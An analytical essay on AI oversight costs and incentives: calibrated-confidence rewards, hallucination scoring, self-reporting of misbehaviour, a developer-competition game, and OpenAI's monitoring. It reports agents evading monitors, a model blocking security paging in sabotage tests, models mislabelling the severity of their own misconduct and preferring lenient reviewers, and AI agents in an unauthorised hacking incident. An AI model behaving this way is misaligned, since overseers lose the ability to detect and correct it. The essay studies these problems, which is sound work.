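A confession describes what went wrong after the fact. A model can also say in advance how likely it is to be wrong. Ordinary training on correct answers discourages this, since a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer, and used the reward

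R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. A model whose best answer has a 60% chance of being right faces these choices:

| What the model does | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its best answer, states 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| Gives its best answer, states 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
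| Gives its best answer, states 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| Gives an answer it knows is wrong, states 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

The model earns the most by reporting the true probability that its answer is right. An honest model whose answer has probability p of being right earns p² on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With the squared term alone, the deliberately wrong answer would earn the most, because the model can forecast its failure perfectly. The same would happen if the squared term were replaced with another common measure, the logarithmic score, since the best answer would then earn about −0.07 on average and the deliberately wrong one 0.

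The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a loss of accuracy, and there was little loss in the experiments. Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They trained other copies on mathematics. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

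| Training | Accuracy on similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, with confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Mathematics, with confidence, after a warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

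A model that was always certain and right 63% of the time would have an error of 0.37. Rewarding honest confidence nearly removed this error and lowered accuracy by less than a point. In the last row, the warm-up taught the model to discuss its uncertainty by imitating 500 written examples, and its accuracy on other subjects was nearly nine points lower than with correctness-only training. Damani and colleagues suspect that the imitation made it forget other skills.

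Most of the overhead is extra computation. On HotpotQA, the model trained to report its confidence wrote 249 tokens per question, 171% more than the correctness-only model's 92, because it analysed its uncertainty before giving a number. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, it wrote 113 tokens, 23% more than the correctness-only model, and its calibration error was still only 0.09. The confidences can partly make up for the extra computation in a system that already takes a vote among several answers, since weighting each vote by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than a plain vote.

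These results come from one small model. On unfamiliar questions its confidence was still unreliable, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. A more basic limit for oversight is that training teaches a model to predict whether its answer will be marked right. With an answer key, that is nearly the same as predicting whether the answer is right. But if a weak judge accepts 90% of a certain kind of answer when only 60% are true, the model gets the most reward by stating 90% confidence.

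### When declining to answer lowers the score

A model that knows its chances are poor can say "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for that. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Out of every 100 questions:

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52 | 22 | 26 |
| o4-mini | 1 | 24 | 75 |

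o4-mini's accuracy is two points higher than the other model's, but it made almost three times as many errors. When it answered, it was right 24% of the time, compared with 46% for the other model. Deducting even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking, giving the other model 22 − 26/20 = 20.7 and o4-mini 24 − 75/20 = 20.25.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that if a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, any guess with some chance of being right beats declining. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading instructions an honest refusal could still score below a fair answer containing made-up facts.

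They proposed a penalty of t/(1 − t) for each wrong answer, stated in the question itself. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

A follow-up in *Nature* shows how much of the apparent tax comes from the scoring. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reran the comparison and found accuracies of 16.0% for GPT-5-mini and 20.6% for o4-mini. They then told both models to guess if unsure, because only correct answers would receive credit. GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% and o4-mini stayed at about 20%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower at first because it answered fewer questions, not because it was less able.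 Its caution was justified, since only about 9% of the extra guesses were right.

The researchers also tested a simple way to make frontier models more cautious. Each model answered twice, compared its answers, and declined to answer if the two differed. The net score below subtracts one point for each error.

| Model | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, with the check | Net score per 100 questions, alone | Net score, with the check |
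|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 |

The same change lowered scores by 3 to 13 points on one measure and raised them by 7 to 23 on the other. When the questions stated the scoring rule, a version of the check improved the score under every penalty. It also improved the score when there was no penalty, in which case the model picked the better of its two answers. Without the check, all four models scored lower under penalties of 3 and 9 than they would have by declining every question.

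Even with better scoring, the check takes three calls to the model instead of one. It also withholds doubtful answers that some users would have welcomed, and users rarely say how sure they want the model to be. A model trained to decline may need less computation in use than one whose every answer is checked. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

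An outside verifier can also decide which answers to withhold. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), a smaller Claude model questioned a larger one about graduate-level science problems. The smaller model accepted 77% of the answers unchanged, and 84.2% of those were right. The process took about three calls per question. With weaker pairs of models on harder questions, the answers the verifier approved were no more likely to be right than the others, or were even less likely to be right.

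### Reports from models that nobody trained to report

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether models would report themselves without special training. They gave four open-weight models one tool for alerting an AI monitor and another for alerting a human. The 150 test cases tempted the models to follow a planted hint, use what looked like a leaked answer, or tailor advice to a detail such as the user's age. GPT-5 read each session and decided whether a report was warranted.

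When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of warranted cases. Requiring them to use a tool at least once raised reports to 87% of the number of warranted cases, and offering a reward for doing so raised them to 147%. These ratios include reports made when there was nothing to report. One model reported itself in 72% of cases, though only 57% warranted it.

Golchin and Wetter's appendix shows that, across all conditions, models reported 478 cases of misbehaviour that GPT-5 rated as medium or high in severity, but labelled 474 of them as low. This supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that models never report severe misbehaviour. A supervisor who read every report would have learned of these cases, but sorting the reports by the models' own severity ratings would have put nearly all of them at the bottom.

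The models also tended to choose the monitor that seemed least strict. When offered an AI monitor and three ranks of human reviewer, they mostly alerted the AI or the junior reviewer, and almost never the most senior one. Golchin and Wetter take this as a preference for leniency and dismiss the models' stated reason of saving human effort. But the experiment can't rule that reason out, since a senior reviewer's time is usually more expensive.

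These models had only been prompted to report, whereas OpenAI's had been trained to, so the 16% doesn't measure how well confessions work. Some of the models also may not have regarded tailoring advice to a user's age as misbehaviour. The low figure does show that a developer can't get the benefit of confessions just by adding a reporting tool. Golchin and Wetter cite an experiment by Bruce Lee, Chen Yueh-Han and Tomek Korbak in which training agents to report their own scheming reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did.

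Asking models in general terms how they behave works even less well. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' direct descriptions of their own conduct had only a 0.04 correlation with what they did, and understated harmful behaviour. Some models also report faults they were not trained to have. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to four such traits, including inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

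False confessions use up supervisors' time. If 1% of answers involve misconduct and the model admits all of it, about 29% of confessions are true when the false-confession rate is 2.5%, and about 5% are true when the rate is 20%.

### Who checks a clean report

A judge can easily check a confession that identifies a specific fault, but checking a report of no faults can be as hard as judging the original answer. Confession training has no opponent to look for what the report left out, so denying a subtle fault may be safer for the model than admitting it.

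A developer could have a critic check a sample of the reports that admit no fault. Suppose the judge verifies 90% of true confessions to some subtle fault but believes 95% of false denials, which gives the model an incentive to deny the fault. If the critic reads a share s of the reports that admit no fault and exposes half of the false ones it reads, the chance that a denial succeeds falls to 0.95 × (1 − 0.5s). This is lower than the 90% chance that a confession is verified when s is above about 11%.

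Random checks on answers needed a penalty many times larger than the gain from lying, because honesty meant giving up that gain. Here the model keeps the reward for its answer whether or not it admits a fault, so checking a small sample can be enough without any extra penalty. The critic still has to be able to find the fault, and the model has to know about it, since Li and colleagues found that training worked much better when the admissions matched what the model believed than when they matched the truth. On questions the model consistently got wrong, teaching it to call its sincere answers false mostly removed the benefit.

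## Whether competing developers would pay

Even a few per cent of added cost can put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals avoid it. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argued that a performance tax of only 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Companies that build products on a language model usually access it through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and can easily switch suppliers. A developer that charges 10% more could lose many of these customers in the long run.

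Leike's example was image generators. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. The products differed in other ways too, as Leike acknowledged, so the restrictions may not explain the difference in adoption.

### A game between two developers

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat safety investment by competing companies as a collective action problem. Each company may underinvest even though all of them would be better off if none did.

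An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two developers, Alpha and Beta, each earn 100 before anyone considers a retrofit. The retrofit costs a developer 10. If only one developer adopts it, customers worth 20 move to the other. Each developer that skips it adds to the risk of a serious accident, which would hurt the whole industry, and this lowers the expected profit of both developers by 15. Their profits, with Alpha's first, are:

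| | Beta adopts | Beta skips |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha adopts | 90, 90 | 55, 105 |
| Alpha skips | 105, 55 | 70, 70 |

Whatever Beta does, Alpha earns 15 more by skipping, and the same is true for Beta. Both therefore skip and earn 70 each, although each would have earned 90 if both had adopted.

More generally, let c be the cost of the retrofit, s the value of the customers who leave a developer that adopts alone, and h the expected harm that each developer without the retrofit does to each of the two. Adopting pays for a single developer only if h is greater than c + s. Both are better off if both adopt than if neither does whenever 2h is greater than c. They will skip a retrofit that both want to see adopted when

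c/2 < h < c + s,

which here is 5 < 15 < 30.

If h is below c/2, neither developer wants the retrofit, even if the other adopts it. Farquhar and colleagues think present risks are limited, so they do not recommend MONA, their method of rewarding each step according to a forecast of its value, for today's systems. A developer that agrees could leave it out without pressure from rivals, so a missing retrofit doesn't prove that competition prevented it.

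A regulator could change the outcome by fining any developer that skips the oversight method. The expected fine has to exceed 15, so a regulator that catches half of the offenders must charge more than 30. Both developers then adopt the method and earn 90 each, so both have a reason to support the rule.

Liability makes a developer account for more of the harm it could cause. If Alpha had to compensate Beta for 15 of expected harm and the public for another 20, skipping would cost Alpha 50 in expected accident losses and save it only 30. This works only if courts can trace an accident to the developer that caused it and the developer can pay.

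Customers can change the result even without a law. If none of them left, adopting the retrofit would cost 10 and save 15, so each developer would adopt it whatever the other did. A developer still gains by adopting alone if the customers it loses are worth less than 5. Leike's point about easy switching implies that s is large.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate. One is trust that the others will cooperate. The other four correspond to changes in the table: a higher payoff when both cooperate (90), a higher payoff for a developer that cooperates alone (55), a lower payoff for a developer that takes advantage of the other's cooperation (105), and a lower payoff when neither cooperates (70).

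If the game is played only once, Alpha earns 105 by skipping and 90 by adopting, even if it is certain that Beta will adopt. But developers release models repeatedly and can respond to each other. Suppose both adopt until one skips, after which neither adopts again. Skipping then gains 15 in the first round and loses 20 in every later one. Adopting is the better choice if a developer values the next round's profit at 15/35, or about 43%, of this round's or more. If the other developer takes four rounds to notice, that minimum rises to (15/35)^(1/4), or about 81%. Cooperation is therefore much harder to sustain when developers can't see what their rivals are doing.

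### Reasons to pay anyway

Some retrofits improve the product, and competition encourages them. Leike observed that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to pretrained models of similar size that had not learned to follow instructions. But such an improvement protects an oversight property only if it depends on that property. Developers can often keep the useful part and drop the oversight, as they did with methods descended from debate and amplification. OpenAI paid people to label steps, for example, whereas Yang and colleagues later took their step signals from an AI analyser.

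Buyers may also pay for work that is easier to check. Suppose a company buys a model-written report for $1, and an employee who costs $60 an hour spends six minutes checking it. The check costs $6. If a clearer report takes five minutes to check, the company saves $1, so it could pay up to $2 for that report without losing money. A 10% tax would add only 10 cents to the original price. These figures are invented, but the reasoning applies wherever a customer's own staff have to read the output.

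It doesn't apply to harms that fall on other people, or to properties that buyers can't observe. Vendors differ in how much of the model's reasoning they show. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Anthropic lets API customers choose between the raw chain of thought, a summary, and a cryptographic signature with no readable text. OpenAI provides only summaries. Google shows the full reasoning in its console but returns only a signature to programs that call the model. Customers who see only summaries can't tell whether the underlying reasoning is getting harder to read, so they can't reward a developer for keeping it readable.

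Hiding a model's reasoning from customers may still help the developer monitor it. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the company hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, to protect it from supervision pressure in the long term. If customers could read the text, OpenAI would presumably want to train the model to make it polite and presentable, which could make it less informative. Pachocki also gives a less important reason, to stop rivals from training their models on it. The amount of reasoning a vendor shows is therefore a poor guide to how much it has spent on oversight.

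Leike's other reply is that AI systems doing safety research inside a company could bear a much larger tax, because they don't compete for customers. Suppose the safety research for a new model would use computing worth 1% of the model's development cost. A tax of 1,000% would raise this to 11%, which a company might accept. A hundredfold increase would make the research cost as much as developing the model. Leike thought that might still be acceptable if the research needed to be done only once, to find a solution that worked for all later models. The question would then be whether humanity could raise the money in time.

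Leike added that the tax on each new model must not be much higher than on the last, or the taxes will compound. He also said that delay still matters, because safety research that falls behind would force developers to slow down.

Both conditions look harder to meet in 2026. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves its own successors because it sees this as the only way to stay at the frontier. If the same internal models do safety research and speed up the development of the next model, a retrofit that makes them ten times as expensive to run weakens the company against its rivals. The company could still use the retrofit for safety research alone if it were willing to run the two kinds of work separately.

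### What OpenAI has paid for

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of what it spends on monitoring, and we can use its record to test these arguments at least roughly. The measures differ in when the company bears the cost and how much outsiders can check.

| Measure | When the cost arises | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping strong training pressure off the reasoning | In training, as improvement forgone | Little without inside access |
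| Testing monitorability and reporting it | Once per model | The results, and most of the tests |
| Monitoring reinforcement learning | Throughout each run | Little without inside access |
| Monitoring customers' use of Astra with tools | On every monitored request | Little without inside access |
| Pausing training | Once, as delay | Little without inside access |

The first two are stated policy. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (April 2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues wrote that OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure directly on chains of thought. They also promised to report monitorability in the system cards for new reasoning models, for as long as it remains an important part of the company's safety strategy. OpenAI had already added monitorability results to the cards of four earlier models.

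Readers can confirm that OpenAI publishes these results, but they can't see how it trains its models. Pachocki says the company has tried to follow the rule against supervising the reasoning, but admits the boundary is blurring. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages.

The larger expenses came after AI agents at OpenAI took part in an unauthorised hacking incident in 2026 involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stricter isolation, broader monitoring and a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI described the new security work as bringing "great cost and delays" to its research. Its *Managing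 frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

These pauses count against the simplest version of Leike's argument, because OpenAI accepted delays while its rivals could keep training. Their timing also matters, because OpenAI already had a monitoring system but had not applied it to every training run and every use of its models with tools. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that, by OpenAI's account, the monitor would probably have caught the Hugging Face activity if it had been running. In the game's terms, the incident raised the company's estimate of h. A developer that hasn't had such an accident may still think the extra coverage isn't worth the expense.

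### The price of monitoring every request

The expanded system starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which use more computing and read the model's actions and available reasoning. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing as the model use it covered, with large differences between workloads.

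Using 20% more computing is twice the tax Leike thought might be prohibitive, but it doesn't mean prices would rise by 20%. For example, if computing makes up half of what customers pay, and 60% of that computing goes to requests that involve tools, OpenAI could monitor only those requests and pass on the whole expense by raising prices 0.5 × 0.6 × 20% = 6%.

OpenAI has now extended monitoring to customers. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost". This is the clearest case of a developer paying for oversight on individual requests in a competitive market. It doesn't show that a developer with a less capable model would do the same, because customers have more reason to accept higher prices or slower service from a company whose model they can't easily replace.

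A one-time training cost is easier to absorb than a recurring one. If an extra training stage costs $10 million and the model then answers 100 billion requests, the stage adds a hundredth of a cent to the cost of each. If the model answers only 100 million requests, the stage adds ten cents. Large developers can therefore spread this cost more easily than small ones, but the cost of monitoring rises with every request for both.

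Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a retrofit of this kind. They add a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output, and it needs neither labels nor a monitor. It improved monitorability in all three models they tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for instance because training had compressed it or taught the model to evade a monitor. But the method applies training pressure directly to the reasoning, and OpenAI's policy is to try to keep such pressure weak. A company would have to satisfy itself that this pressure is safe before adopting the method for its lower cost.

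### What outsiders found

In October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, had spent three weeks testing the system as it stood on 21 July. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when testing began.

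In its August announcement, OpenAI had described frontier reinforcement learning runs as a particular focus of its earlier monitoring. The two accounts may refer to different runs or dates, but anyone relying only on the company's description would have overestimated the coverage. By 29 October, when OpenAI published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra. METR's findings concern the July system, so they can't confirm that the newer one works as described.

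### The decision to release Astra

GPT-6 Astra was a harder test of OpenAI's priorities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is more difficult to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When a user told it, for example, to avoid certain words there, it complied in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

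Most of the fall in monitorability came from shorter reasoning that left out evidence the monitor needed. Customers want shorter reasoning, though, because it takes less time and computing. OpenAI could recover part of the loss by making Astra write more, but that would make every request cost more.

OpenAI released the model anyway. It argued mainly that Astra respects safety and security restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and that most of the evidence of evasion came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. Monitors that saw the model's actions also did much better than those that read only its reasoning. In one set of sabotage tests, Astra almost never escaped a sensitive monitor that could see everything it did, although it sometimes kept the production system from paging the security team.

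The release therefore shows that OpenAI will accept some loss of monitorability for a more capable model, while spending more on other kinds of oversight. It doesn't show how much more loss OpenAI would accept. OpenAI says it will not accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it doesn't state the limit. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reported Pachocki's assurance that OpenAI was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable. Outsiders have no figure to check either commitment against.

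Other leading developers have reported similar trends. Davies and Bearman cite Google DeepMind's statement that Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning remains legible. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos 5.1 has slightly more control over its reasoning than an earlier Mythos model.

Competition could explain a decline at all three companies, but so could ordinary technical progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models can do more without written reasoning when their base model gets better at predicting text or when their architecture changes in certain ways. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can also give a model more control over its reasoning. OpenAI expects models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as they grow more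 intelligent. If it is right, developers will eventually have to give up some of the main ways of improving a model to keep its reasoning monitorable. A developer has far more to lose by doing that alone than by paying for a monitor.

### Disclosure as a remedy

Developers could at least make the decline visible. Davies and Bearman propose that they regularly report five things:

- whether qualified outsiders can read the raw chain of thought and check the basic architecture
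- how readable the reasoning is
- how faithfully it reflects what the model computed
- how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
- how much better the monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone

They chose these from 21 candidates, which they scored for informativeness, ease of reporting and three other qualities. One author assigned the scores and another reviewed them, so they warn that the exact rankings are only indicative. They left the choice of tests to the developers, partly to make it harder to train a model for a particular test.

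Davies and Bearman's audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which covers disclosures up to mid-October 2026, gives all three full marks on the last of its five indicators and partial marks on the other four. They conclude that full reporting is feasible because at least one developer has reported each indicator, but by their own marks none of the three has fully reported any of the first four. The companies also use different definitions and tests, so it is hard for one to tell whether another is doing better or worse.

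Davies and Bearman think disclosure would help partly by assuring each developer that the others are also paying for oversight. In the two-developer game, assurance alone achieves nothing, because skipping oversight is most profitable when the rival adopts it. Disclosure helps if developers can respond to what they learn. With prompt disclosure, Alpha would notice that Beta had stopped after one round instead of four, which would make cooperation much easier to sustain. Reports every quarter or with every model, as Davies and Bearman suggest, would work better for this than an occasional audit.

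Disclosure can also damage a company's reputation, which gives it less reason to skip oversight. In the best available test, Astra, this effect was not strong enough. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the reported change in Astra's architecture, if real, might be the "single worst development" for AI safety so far. Senator Chris Van Hollen also questioned OpenAI. The company released the model while openly acknowledging the problem, and Davies and Bearman conclude that reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

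OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen but did not fully explain why, and it has not clearly confirmed whether Astra uses the looped design described in the press. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report changes of this kind. In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies to share evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training method. It also proposes that companies publish a policy on how they would weigh performance against monitorability, and that outsiders verify how much computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps.

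Such details are commercially sensitive. Davies and Bearman quote Anthropic's warning that information about architectures carries a high risk of leaking, and they would limit access to embedded evaluators, governments and accredited researchers. This has some precedent, since several developers gave METR access to internal models and their raw reasoning for a pilot assessment in early 2026. Such access is also the only way to check most of the measures OpenAI says it has adopted.

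### Attempts at a shared limit

Some company leaders have begun to ask for rules that would also bind their rivals. Pachocki wants voluntary safety frameworks to become widely mandated standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, and hopes that companies will slow down voluntarily until then. The game predicts this of a developer that would accept a burden if others had to bear it too, although a developer gives up much less by asking for a rule than by acting without one.

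On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

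The exchange shows that two direct competitors will publish comparable figures when a shared limit is under discussion, but these two agreed on no limit and disagreed about the measurement any agreement would depend on. The choice of measure could also affect oversight. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that improvements in perplexity consistently increase what models can do without writing out their reasoning, and asks all leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models. A limit on perplexity might therefore slow one cause of declining monitorability. But if Kaplan is right that developers would respond with more reinforcement learning, the limit could also give models more control over the reasoning they do write.
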